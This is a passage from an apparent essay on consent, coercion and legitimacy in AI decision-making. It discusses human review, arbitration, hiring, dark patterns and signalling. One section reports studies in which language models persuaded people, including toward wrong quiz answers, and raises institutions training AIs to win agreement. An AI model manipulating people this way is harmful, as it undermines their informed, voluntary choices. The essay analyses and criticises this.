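Human review works only some of the time, so Green's proposal is sensible. He would replace the general faith in human oversight with *institutional* oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, while it is still easy to decide against it, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them.

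### When people discover that a safeguard is empty

Psychologists worried about empty safeguards long before AI. In 2005, MacCoun called procedural fairness a double-edged sword because an authority can use it to pacify people. The authority may need to give them little real influence to do so, since the students valued a chance to speak even after their target was set.

Pretending to give people a say can also backfire. In the 1970s, Robert Folger and colleagues described a *frustration effect*, in which people who have had a say become more dissatisfied than people who had none. This can happen when they have reason to think their say was a sham, for example because the results stay bad or others call the results unfair. Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel studied *pseudo voice* at work in *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* (2012). Employees who thought managers asked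 for their opinions without meaning to consider them spoke up less, and there was more conflict among colleagues. The study was a survey, so unhappy employees may have been more suspicious of their managers to begin with.

An institution that only pretends to listen therefore takes a risk, but the risk depends on whether people can find out. Employees deal with the same managers every week and will eventually notice that nothing they say makes a difference. A job applicant usually deals with an employer once. If she records a statement for an AI that ignores it, she will probably never know, and neither will the next applicant. Institutions increasingly use AI for one-off decisions like these, where the fear of being found out protects people least.

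Vignette experiments have the same limitation. In the robot-court stories, the algorithm assessed what John told it at his hearing. A real court could promise to do this but discard the transcript, and a survey of the public would not reveal that it had.

### What ratings can establish about legitimacy

Perception studies can show what people object to and which changes would satisfy them. If most people think a company has no right to use software to make a certain decision, the company can't honestly claim public support. The studies can also help predict the complaints and lawsuits an institution may face if it ignores strong objections.

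Even unanimous approval can't show that a decision-maker has the right to decide. People may approve because they don't know how the system works, or because it treats someone else badly. How much their approval counts as evidence depends partly on whether it would change if the safeguard got worse. Researchers can test this by varying the quality of a safeguard as well as its presence.

On this test, condemnation of race-based decisions deserves considerable weight, because people still condemned them even with an appeal or a good outcome. Approval of human review deserves much less, since most people approved just as much when the reviewer hardly looked. Approval of reasons falls in between, because people preferred informative reasons but gave some credit to empty ones.

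Fairness ratings would be more informative if participants knew what an auditor would know. Researchers could tell them that a judge spends 20 seconds on each recommendation and changes one in 200, then ask again whether the procedure is fair. This would come closer to measuring what people could reasonably accept on reflection. Institutions could publish the same figures, along with how often the reviewers' changes turned out to be right, but few have a reason to while a brief review gets as much approval as a thorough one.

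## What would make consent to an AI decision valid?

Consent can give an AI judge permission to decide a case, because it changes what others are entitled to do. Someone who says in a survey that an AI judge seems fair has not given it that permission.

Philosophers usually consider consent valid only if the person is competent to decide, has adequate information, acts voluntarily and expresses agreement. Consent also permits only what falls within its scope, and the person can normally withdraw it. Most of this thinking comes from medicine, where a patient who agrees to have her appendix removed knows roughly what the surgeon will do. Someone who agrees to let an AI settle a dispute cannot know what it will decide. She is delegating a judgment, so she needs to understand who or what will decide, on what basis and within what limits.

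People can delegate a judgment without giving up their autonomy. Beauchamp and Childress argue in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* that a person can autonomously choose to accept an authority, as many patients do when they follow medical advice.

### Authorising a decision-maker and waiving a claim

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, distinguished two senses of informed consent. A person gives *autonomous authorisation* when she intentionally authorises someone to do something, with substantial understanding and without others controlling her choice. *Effective consent* is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old may autonomously authorise a treatment even though the hospital's rules do not recognise her consent, while an adult who ticks a box without reading the text beside it may satisfy the rules without authorising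 anything.

Institutions easily overlook authorisation. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) cites a 1982 survey that asked US physicians what the term meant. Only 26% said it had anything to do with a patient's permission or agreement, and most seem to have thought it meant explaining things to patients. A company makes the same mistake when it announces its use of AI and treats everyone who stays as having consented.

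Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish understanding *that* one is authorising something from understanding *what* one is authorising. Software can easily obscure the first. For example, returning Doctronic patients might not realise that they are authorising the AI to make decisions once it does more than advise.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), describe consent as a *waiver*, in which a person gives up specific claims against someone and keeps the rest. A tenant who lets a plumber in waives her claim that he stay out of her home, but not her claim that he leave her letters alone. Someone who lets an AI assess her insurance claim gives up an assessment by a human, but keeps her claims to honest treatment, privacy and freedom from discrimination.

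The autonomous authorisation and waiver accounts of consent are compatible. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (2023) combines them by treating autonomous authorisation as the way a person waives a protection, within precise limits. The first account explains why the consent is her own act, while the second explains how much it covers. For AI decisions, the waiver account has the advantage of setting an achievable standard, since a person can know which claims she is giving up without knowing how a neural network works. But she can know that she has given up a human's judgment without knowing whether the exchange is a good one.

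### What must a person know about a system nobody can fully explain?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it works, and their patients could still consent to taking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, philosophers generally accept that a patient can give informed consent to taking a drug before research has revealed its side effects. Some add that consent can be valid when a person knows she understands little and wants to go ahead anyway. Concealment is different because it stops her from taking her ignorance into account. An AI provider should therefore disclose both what it knows and what it does not know about its system.

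People may also prefer to skip the details. In a University of Oxford lecture on clinical trials, the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan points out that if valid consent requires participants to understand what researchers disclose, they cannot also have a right to waive the disclosure. One solution is to require understanding of only a few facts. People could then decline to read about an AI's design, but they would have to know that an AI will decide and whether its decision binds them.

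Beyond this minimum, the system's *error rates* matter most, and an overall figure can mislead. Suppose an AI settles 1,000 disputes between shops and customers, the customers deserve to win half of them, and the AI decides 90% correctly. If 90 of its 100 mistakes favour the shops, it wrongly rejects 18% of good claims (90 ÷ 500) but upholds only 2% of bad ones (10 ÷ 500). A customer who hears only that the system is 90% accurate would reasonably assume that she and the shop face the same risk of a wrong decision.

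She also needs to know the criteria the system applies and who set its goal. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), gives the example of a bank that wants its software to avoid risky borrowers, even if that means turning away some reliable ones. The software could meet the bank's goal perfectly while misjudging many applicants. An applicant who believes it is meant to assess her as accurately as possible has misunderstood what she is agreeing to.

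To give valid consent, a person should also know how to contest the decision, including the deadline, the cost and whether the reviewer can change the result. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that individuals should have a right, modelled on due process, to challenge AI decisions. Agreeing to a decision that can be appealed is a smaller commitment than agreeing to one that can't, so a person who learns about the appeal only afterwards did not know how much she was committing to.

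Valid consent does not require a full account of how the system reached its result. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. But Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they judge, and that using opaque systems sometimes breaches those duties. If so, telling people that a system is opaque is not always enough, and the decision-maker may need to ask them to waive the consideration they are owed.

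### Does consent survive a model update?

Consent covers an action only as it was described. Two firms that agree to let a named arbitrator hear their case have not agreed to let her colleague hear it. If they agree instead to let an association choose the arbitrator, it can appoint the colleague. Similarly, consent to one version of an AI doesn't cover the next version, but consent to "the provider's current system" might. The broader description is more convenient, but the more systems it covers, the less the firms know about the one that will decide their case.

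Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) raise a similar problem in *Can AI be Consentful?*, arguing that people's consent to the use of their data in training generative AI loses validity as further training takes the model away from what they originally agreed to. For consent to AI decisions, a reasonable test is whether an update changes anything the person needed to know, such as the criteria or the error rates. A redesigned upload page would not matter, but an update that raises overall accuracy from 90% to 93% while making the system worse at reading handwriting would matter to a firm whose case rests on handwritten delivery notes.

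A provider can't know in advance which changes to an AI will matter to whom, so the simplest solution is to keep the same version for every dispute already under way, unless both sides agree to switch.

### When does withdrawal stop being possible?

As Pistilli and Trevelin note, consent can be a permission or a binding commitment. A patient who agrees to surgery gives permission and can change her mind until the surgeon begins, and often later. Research participants may leave a trial at any time. Parties to binding arbitration commit to each other, and if either could leave at will, whoever expected to lose would leave.

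A fair deadline for withdrawing from arbitration falls before either side learns the likely result. Human procedures usually leave plenty of time before then, because appointing an arbitrator and gathering evidence takes weeks. An AI could issue a decision seconds after a person clicks "I agree", which may leave her no time to withdraw. A provider that wants valid consent should delay the decision, even though speed is one of the attractions of using AI.

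A job applicant can withdraw from AI screening, and the employer can delete her score, but if her interview has already been used to train the model, removing its influence may be impractical. *Consent as a compositional act* (2024), on the use of health data, notes that discussions of informed consent hardly mention revocation. An employer should therefore ask separately for permission to assess an applicant and permission to train on her data.

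### Agreeing to a procedure without agreeing to the result

Suppose a builder and a window supplier disagree about who should pay for a delay that cost $300,000. The supplier thinks it has a 60% chance of winning that sum, whether a human or an AI decides. Arbitration would cost it $60,000 with a human and $36,000 with an AI:

human arbitrator: 0.6 × $300,000 − $60,000 = $120,000

AI arbitrator: 0.6 × $300,000 − $36,000 = $144,000

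The supplier can sensibly choose the AI while knowing that the supplier has a 40% chance of losing. If it loses, it cannot object that it never agreed to that result, because it agreed to a procedure that could produce either one. The builder agreed to the same procedure, accepting the risk of losing and giving up the chance to go to court. If the loser could reject the decision afterwards, the procedure would not settle the dispute, and neither side would have had much reason to pay for it.

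This reasoning depends on both sides getting the procedure they chose. If the contract promised human review of the AI's draft and nobody reviewed it, the supplier never agreed to the process that was used. The same applies if the award covers a matter the firms didn't submit, such as an older debt.

The reasoning also fails if one side secretly knew that the odds were in its favour. The builder might have run hundreds of practice cases through the same model and found that it nearly always rules for builders. The supplier would then have agreed because it thought both sides were taking a risk, when the builder was taking hardly any.

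Mistakes are harder to classify. An ordinary error does not release the loser, because both firms knew that any arbitrator makes mistakes. But if the AI bases its award on an invoice it invented, the supplier can fairly say that it agreed to a judgment based on the evidence and did not get one.

### Two firms and a shopper

Now suppose the builder and the supplier sign their agreement after the dispute has arisen. A shopper, by contrast, buys a $900 treadmill online and ticks a box to accept the seller's terms, which send any dispute to binding AI arbitration. The treadmill breaks after two months, and the seller refuses a refund.

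| Condition | The two firms | The shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Each director has authority to sign and can take legal advice | She is an adult who can manage her own affairs |
| Information | Both can ask for error rates and try the system | She has not read the clause, which names no system |
| Voluntariness | Either can insist on a human arbitrator | She can refuse only by not buying from this seller |
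| Expression | They sign an agreement about AI arbitration | She ticks one box for the purchase and all the terms |
| Scope | One known dispute and one version of the system | Any future dispute and whatever system the seller then uses |
| Withdrawal | Either can leave until both have submitted evidence | She cannot leave once she has bought the treadmill |

The firms meet every condition, but a small change in their circumstances could mean they no longer do. For example, if the supplier got most of its orders from the builder, it might not feel free to refuse. The next section discusses when such pressure invalidates consent.

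The shopper is competent, and her choice may be voluntary if other shops sell treadmills without such a clause. Her consent fails mainly because she meant to buy a treadmill and did not know that she was also authorising an AI to make decisions. At most she gave effective consent, and whether the law recognises even that is a separate question.

Some philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough for valid consent, even if the person fails to take it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have in mind cases such as when a researcher explains a trial properly but the participant still does not understand it. The shopper could have read the seller's terms, but her opportunity to understand was much poorer. If the terms run to 20,000 words and she reads 250 words a minute, reading them would take 80 minutes, and she would still not learn how often the AI makes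 mistakes.

A better defence of the clause is that the shopper trusted the seller to choose a reasonable procedure. Beauchamp and Childress allow that a patient who signs a form unread may, out of trust, authorise her doctor to proceed without authorising the specific treatment. But a doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest, whereas the seller will be the shopper's opponent in any dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that robust consent is needed more when the person asking for it has a conflict of interest and nobody supervises him. Both may be true of a seller that chooses and pays for the arbitrator.

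The seller could get better consent by asking her again after the treadmill breaks, when she knows what is at stake and has a reason to read the terms. It could also agree to be bound by the AI's award while leaving her free to reject it. A seller that believes its system is fair would lose little by this, since most customers would presumably accept a fair award.

### What consent cannot authorise

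People can waive only their own claims. A builder and a supplier may agree to let an AI divide the cost of a delay between them, but their agreement cannot make a subcontractor who did not consent pay a share. Divorcing parents could agree to let an AI divide their furniture, but their agreement carries less weight on where their daughter will live, because that decision is about her life as well as theirs.

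Consent can change what outsiders should do. *Advance research directives* (2021) describes it as a speech act that removes a reason third parties would otherwise have had to stop an action. If a tenant freely chooses to let an AI settle her rent dispute, a friend who distrusts AI should not block it on her behalf. Other tenants can still object if the same system sets their rents.

People also cannot waive certain rights at all. The standard example is that nobody can validly agree to become a slave. According to *Waiving legal rights in research* (Resnik and Parasidis, 2013), US federal rules forbid consent forms that ask research participants to waive their legal rights. One reason for such a rule is that institutions would otherwise put the waiver in every form. For the same reason, an AI provider should not be able to make people give up any remedy for fraud or discrimination as a condition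 of using its service.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some people think that nobody should lose the right to have a human decide. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026), for example, argues from human dignity that institutions should not leave decisions about credit, health care, employment or criminal justice entirely to machines.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) finds no moral basis for a general right to have a human decide. He focuses mainly on predictions that governments make in large numbers, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. He rejects the argument that humans are more accurate, because machines often make fewer errors at tasks that both can do. Under public pressure, Flint, Michigan, gave up software that was good at finding defective water pipes and returned to human judgment, and it then found far fewer defective pipes.

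Huq also rejects the claim that human decisions show more respect. A welfare applicant may find it more humiliating to have a hurried stranger examine her failings than to have a machine do it. Some people want a human to decide because they hope for mercy, but nobody has a right to mercy. Huq gives more weight to the worry that AI gives governments and large companies more power over everyone else. He doubts that individuals could correct this by each demanding a human decision, and would rather tackle the concentration of power directly.

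Huq instead proposes a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*, one made by a system that does not rely on flawed data, meets common standards of performance and respects due process, privacy and equality. Cary Coglianese, another law professor, agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, and suggests that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. He points to eBay, where customers who use the automated dispute tool are apparently more inclined to return than those who never have a dispute.

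The limits Huq accepted on automating decisions were technical. In 2020 he saw no reason to expect that machines could make decisions with an ethical element in the foreseeable future. Language models can now process arguments, assess them and give reasons, so a limit based on what machines cannot do excludes fewer decisions than it did. Anyone who still wants a human judge needs an argument that would hold even if the AI decided well.

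Susienka argues that a person facing life in prison deserves to have someone grasp what the sentence will mean for her and take responsibility for it, even if an AI would choose the same sentence. An official who only reads out the AI's result does not do this. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) also argue that human failings do not justify a switch to machines, because judging people involves special emotional and moral considerations.

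Susienka's argument is strongest when the human decision-maker actually considers the person affected, which a right to a human decision cannot guarantee. Susienka doubts that having a human approve an AI's output would be enough.

It is also unclear whether a person could waive the right. A defendant who distrusts the local judges might prefer an AI, and it would be odd to refuse her for the sake of her own dignity. But Susienka thinks that delegating such decisions also degrades the people who delegate them and weakens citizens' sense of responsibility for their society. If so, the defendant's consent is not enough, because the delegation affects other people too.

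Shany argues in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023) that the right to a human decision maker is becoming a human right, which would make it inalienable. But the laws he surveys differ on whether it is a ban on automated decisions, an opt-out or an appeal. Under an opt-out or an appeal, a defendant could still choose the AI.

The most defensible version is a limited right to have a decision made by a human, with the time and authority to decide differently, when that decision would seriously harm someone. *AllotNet* (2026), on the allocation of humanitarian aid, adopts a related rule under which the system may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone by itself, because some mistakes cause only a wasted trip while others leave a person without aid. Someone who agrees with Huq that machines are often more accurate could accept this rule, because it depends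 on how much harm a mistake would do rather than on whether humans or machines make more of them.

### Is individual consent the wrong tool?

The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls the usual approach to privacy *self-management*, because it gives people information and leaves them to protect themselves. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argues that this is too much for people to manage, partly because they deal with too many organisations. If each of the 100 or more jobs in Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday had come with a notice that took 20 minutes to read, he would have needed at least 33 hours to read all the notices.

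Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), argue that better notices would not solve the problem. A notice short enough to read leaves out details that matter, and hardly anyone can follow a complete one. Consent also fails to protect those who refuse. If enough applicants let an employer study how their career histories relate to how long they stay in the job, the employer can predict how long a similar applicant who declined to take part would stay.

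Individuals can't detect some harms on their own. One rejected applicant can't tell whether software rejects older people more often, because that takes data on thousands of applications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about research on anonymised health records, where the main risk is a data breach. Few patients can assess that risk, so technical and legal safeguards may protect them better than a consent form.

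One response is to reform consent. *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research* (2024) lists several proposals, including dynamic consent, in which people update their choices over time, and consent for governance, in which they agree to how an institution will oversee the use of their data instead of approving each use. It concludes that none of them solves every problem. Dynamic consent could even make Solove's problem worse, because people would have more requests to answer.

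A person needs to understand a good deal before she can validly authorise an AI to decide, but she can validly refuse while understanding very little. Doctors may not force an operation on a competent patient just because she has misunderstood the facts. Similarly, an applicant doesn't have to understand a hiring model to insist that a person assess her. The complexity of AI therefore weakens consent as a justification for using a system much more than it weakens the case for letting people refuse.

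On this view, regulators and independent auditors should check what individuals cannot, such as bias and error rates, before anyone is asked to consent. Individuals would keep the few choices they can make sensibly, such as whether an AI's decision will bind them. Their consent would not excuse a bad system, but the right to refuse would give them some protection against institutions imposing even a good one. That protection is weaker when people lose more by refusing. For example, many job applicants could not realistically refuse an AI decision if refusing meant giving up the job.

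## Can the design of a system coerce consent?

An employer that requires applicants to accept AI screening leaves them free to refuse by not applying, but someone who needs the work may feel she has no choice. Whether her agreement is valid depends on the kind of pressure she is under and who is responsible for it. Consent can also fail without any pressure, for example when a website hides the button for refusing.

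### Threats, offers and baselines

Most philosophers who write about coercion start from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. In a simplified version of his account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one person coerces another by credibly telling her that he will make some action worse for her, so that she avoids it at least partly for that reason. A robber who demands "your money or your life" does this. But an employer that rejects anyone who refuses AI screening also makes refusal unattractive, as does a travel agent who gives no holiday to people who don't pay. Nozick therefore needed a way to tell threats, which can coerce, from ordinary offers.

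He compared each proposal with a *baseline*, meaning how things would normally go for the person. The robber is making a threat because people normally keep both their money and their lives, whereas the travel agent is making an offer because people don't normally get a free holiday.

"Normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to spare him one beating if he does a certain task. This is better than what usually happens, but nobody should be beaten at all, so the proposal still seems to be a threat. Nozick resolves this by judging the proposal against whichever of the two the recipient prefers.

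Nozick's rule gives an odd result for hiring. Suppose a firm's recruiters read every application until last month, when the firm switched to AI, and it never owed applicants a human reader. An applicant would prefer the old practice as the baseline, so by this rule the firm is threatening her. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to baselines of this kind. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) explains that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, but is only making them a poorer offer. The firm could argue that it, too, is only making applicants a poorer offer.

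Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline throughout. On his account, a proposal is coercive if it threatens to leave a person worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. An employer that says "accept AI screening or do not apply" makes such a threat only if it owes applicants a human assessment. If it doesn't, its proposal is not coercive, however badly someone needs the job.

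The answer changes when the person is already entitled to what she would lose. A public hospital that told a patient to accept an AI's treatment decision or go untreated would be threatening to withhold care it owes her. A company that made its staff accept AI appraisals before paying them wages they had already earned would also be making a threat. These cases meet both conditions, because few people can do without medical care or a month's pay.

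On Wertheimer's account, then, one must establish that applicants have a right to a human decision before one can call AI screening coercive, so calling it coercive cannot prove that they have the right. According to Kiener's *Coercion*, another encyclopedia entry, critics of such *moralised* accounts call them circular. They also point out that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone, although he is doing nothing wrong.

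Some of these critics think offers can coerce too. Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's mother has sex with him. The millionaire did not cause the illness and is offering something she had no claim to, but Feinberg counts the offer as coercive because her only alternative is unacceptable. For David Zimmerman, it also matters whether the person making the offer is keeping the other from something better. In his example, an employer offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island. The offer is coercive if the employer has been stopping people from building boats, but not if the worker is stranded only through bad luck.

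Under Feinberg's standard, AI screening could coerce an applicant who will lose her home unless she finds work. Under Zimmerman's, it would coerce her only if the employer had helped remove her other options, for example by agreeing with its competitors that none of them would offer screening by a human.

Whether consent is valid depends more on who is responsible for the lack of options than on how desperate the person is. A patient with a burst appendix has no acceptable alternative to surgery, yet she can validly consent to it, and the surgeon would wrong her by refusing to operate because she was under too much pressure. Feinberg's example is still troubling, but it may be better to say that the millionaire *exploits* the mother by taking unfair advantage of a need he did not create. Kiener notes that defenders of non-moralised accounts often admit they need some value judgment to explain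 when coercion invalidates consent.

### When every employer uses the same system

An applicant may have few options even though no single employer has coerced her. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) argues that to run her own life, a person needs, among other things, independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive, but who can decide only things like whether to eat now or later. The man isn't in charge of his life, even though nobody is threatening him and he makes choices all day.

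An employer that insists on AI screening barely reduces an applicant's options if other employers don't. Some applicants do refuse. Job seekers told Fortune (2025) that they would rather miss an opportunity than be interviewed by an AI, because they thought a company whose managers won't make time for an interview is unlikely to be a good place to work. Refusing is much easier for people who already have a job or savings.

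Refusing is also harder if most employers screen in the same way. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring* cites a figure that 90% of companies use AI to filter applications, though this doesn't show how many let the software reject people without human review. A study of one vendor's screening algorithms covered 3 million applicants and 4 million applications. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce, according to Feedbagel's *Study Finds Racial Disparities and Homogeneous Rejection Patterns in Algorithmic Hiring Systems* (2026). One of the researchers told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the vendor trained a separate model for each role on the firm's current employees, so an applicant can face a similar obstacle at otherwise unrelated firms.

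The 4% figure measures repeated rejection rather than a lack of human alternatives, and most people who applied to ten positions were not rejected from all ten. But the figure suggests that applying to ten employers may give someone fewer than ten separate chances.

Raz's account has a practical weakness because it doesn't identify who should remedy a lack of options. Each employer can truthfully reply that it is only one among many. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* goes further and argues that there is no plausible case for giving everyone in a society an adequate range of options, because the standard is more demanding than people suppose. Even if he is right, regulators could still keep one kind of option available, for example by requiring large employers to assess people without AI on request. A shortage of options is therefore a better argument for regulation than for treating any particular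 applicant's consent as invalid.

### Manipulation

A coerced person usually knows what is happening to her and can explain afterwards why she gave in, but a manipulated person often can't. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. An employer that openly says "accept AI screening or do not apply" is not manipulating anyone. It would be manipulating an applicant if it knew from her browsing that she was anxious about money and timed its request for consent to reach her late at night before her rent was due.

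The three wrongs affect consent differently:

| | What makes it wrong | When "accept AI screening or do not apply" would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Someone threatens to take away what the person is owed, or blocks her other options | The employer owes her a human assessment, or helped remove the alternatives |
| Exploitation | Someone uses a stronger position to take an unfair share of the benefits | The employer saves money on screening and leaves desperate applicants to bear the cost of its mistakes |
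| Manipulation | Someone covertly exploits weaknesses in how the person decides | The employer disguises the choice or hides how to refuse |

Exploitation does not always invalidate consent. A worker can knowingly accept an unfair wage because it is better than nothing. Cancelling the agreement might leave her with nothing, so the remedy is usually to improve the terms.

Manipulation is more damaging to consent, though philosophers disagree about why. Susser and colleagues hold that it threatens people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would need evidence that a particular technology reduces autonomy. This objection matters less for consent than for autonomy. If a company tricks a customer into ticking a box, it should not be able to rely on the tick as consent, even if she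 remains fully autonomous.

### Making refusal slower or dearer

Many institutions offer a human alternative but make people wait longer or pay more for it. This can produce high rates of acceptance without changing anyone's mind, as a simple model with invented numbers shows.

Suppose people's preferences for a human decision are spread evenly from −1 (strongly prefers the AI) to +1 (strongly prefers the human). Refusing the AI has a cost *c*, measured on the same scale, such as a longer wait. A person accepts the AI unless her preference for a human is greater than *c*, which gives:

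share who accept the AI = (1 + *c*) ÷ 2

share of those accepting who would have preferred a human = *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

| Cost of refusing | Accept the AI | Of those, would have preferred a human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

At a cost of 0.6, an institution could report that four out of five people chose its AI, even though the public is evenly divided. At a cost of 1, nobody refuses, and the institution might conclude that it no longer needs to offer a human.

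Of the Philippine job applicants, 78% chose the AI interviewer, which was available sooner, but it is hard to tell how many applicants actually preferred it. In the same model, 78% of a group with evenly divided preferences would also choose it if the penalty for refusing were 0.56.

People can accept an AI decision reluctantly without being coerced, just as someone who takes the bus because taxis are expensive has still chosen freely. Whether the design is coercive depends on why the alternative is more expensive or slower. If a human review costs an arbitration provider $300 more than an AI review, the provider can reasonably charge $300 more for it, but if it charges $2,000 more, most of the difference is a penalty for refusing the AI. A delay is likewise a penalty if the company holds requests for three weeks before passing them on, but not if people wait because there are few reviewers.

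An institution can also gradually turn a real cost into a penalty. Suppose a benefits office introduces AI decisions, finds that 80% of claimants accept them, and dismisses most of its human caseworkers. The wait for a human then grows from one week to ten, so more people choose the AI, which seems to justify dismissing more caseworkers. The office has itself removed the alternative, like Zimmerman's employer on the island, though each step may look like a response to demand. By the end, it can no longer treat claimants' choices as evidence of what they want.

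### Defaults, friction and bundling

Websites can also discourage refusal with *dark patterns*, designs that confuse people or steer them into choices they might not otherwise make. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested how well these work. They told a large sample of American survey respondents that they had been enrolled in a data protection plan, which would start charging them after a free period. Some participants saw simple buttons to accept or decline.

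A second group saw mild dark patterns. They could choose "accept and continue", which was marked as recommended, or "other options", and to decline, they had to say that they did not want to protect their data. A third group faced more aggressive obstacles, including screens about identity theft that they could not skip for several seconds.

| Design | Accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Simple accept and decline buttons | 11.3% |
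| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

The acceptance rate was 11.3% on the simple screen and 25.8% under the mild design. If the mild design put off nobody who would otherwise have accepted, about 56% of the people who accepted under it would have declined on the simple screen ((25.8 − 11.3) ÷ 25.8). The company would have a record of agreement from everyone who accepted, but most of them would have agreed because of the page's design.

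Only the aggressive design made people angry, so a company has more to gain from being subtle. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild design. In a second experiment, hiding information, asking trick questions and making it tedious to decline were particularly effective, while telling people to hurry was not. Charging more for the plan made little difference once dark patterns were in use.

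Participants in these experiments weren't agreeing to let an AI decide something about them. They had little reason to want the plan, and refusing it took only some time and patience. A patient or job applicant might read the screen more carefully because more depends on it, or click faster to get to the service. The experiments do show that an institution can't infer what people want from an acceptance rate without knowing what the page looked like. It could test the page's effect by showing a random half of users a version on which accepting and refusing take the same number of clicks.

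*Bundling* makes people accept an AI decision-maker to get something else. The shopper in the previous section, who had to accept AI arbitration to buy a treadmill, could have gone to another shop. She would have less choice if her electricity supplier had the same clause. Bundling is easier to defend when the decision is part of the service. A lender has to assess people before it lends to them, so it can reasonably make an assessment a condition of the loan. It does not need borrowers to agree that an AI will settle any later complaint against it, and many would agree only because they need the money.

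### AI that persuades people to agree

An institution could also use an AI to talk people into accepting an AI's decision. The Philippine AI interviewer's calls to undecided applicants seem harmless if it gave them accurate information. But companies could train such a system to get agreement, and there is now good evidence that language models are persuasive.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. In it, 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual helped much less. Giving people a lot of information worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims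 less accurate.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared how well Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and humans paid for succeeding could steer people towards right or wrong answers on a quiz. Quiz takers chatted with either the AI or a human, and followed the AI about 68% of the time and the human about 60%. The AI was more persuasive both when it helped people by steering them towards right answers and when it harmed them by steering them towards wrong ones.

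Neither experiment tested whether an AI can get people to agree to give up a human decision. Participants risked nothing by changing their opinion about taxation, and quiz takers had only a small bonus at stake. A patient might be more cautious, or might defer to an AI that seems better informed about her illness than she is. Both experiments also used models that are now well behind the best available, so the results may understate what current systems can do.

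Consent can be valid even when an AI persuaded someone to give it. An AI that truthfully tells a patient it makes half as many errors as the clinic's doctors has given her a good reason to choose it. Persuasion becomes manipulation when it relies on false or selectively presented facts, or on pressure the person doesn't notice. Manipulation is hard to detect in conversations because each person hears something different. A provider that wants reliable consent should give everyone the same short description of both options, and any AI that discusses them should try to inform people rather than get them to agree. Auditors could check this by comparing acceptance rates between people who talked to the AI and people who only read the description.

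### What a choice tells the employer

Even a free, fast and clearly labelled human alternative can have a hidden drawback if people's choices affect how the institution judges them. *Choice as Signal*, by Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, models this problem in hiring, drawing on the Philippine experiment. Applicants know something about their own strengths and choose the interviewer they expect will make them look better. An employer that sees the choice can therefore learn something about the applicant before the interview.

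*Bayes' rule*, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new information, shows how much the employer could learn. In this invented example, half of 1,000 applicants are strong, and 90% of strong applicants and 60% of weak ones choose the AI:

| | Choose the AI | Choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 450 | 50 |
| Weak applicants | 300 | 200 |
| Chance that an applicant in this group is strong | 450 ÷ 750 = 60% | 50 ÷ 250 = 20% |

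An applicant who asks for a human looks only a third as likely to be strong as one who accepts the AI. This is unfair to the 50 strong applicants who wanted a human for some other reason, such as objecting to being judged by software. If they realise what the employer will infer, some of them will choose the AI to avoid looking weak. That makes asking for a human look even worse, and eventually hardly anybody may dare to do it.

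Choosing the AI can also be the unfavorable signal. In the Philippine experiment, applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI. If a pool had equal numbers of strong and weak applicants, and 70% of the strong and 90% of the weak chose the AI, an applicant who chose it would have a 44% chance of being strong, compared with 75% for one who chose a human. People who accepted the AI because it was convenient would then be at a disadvantage.

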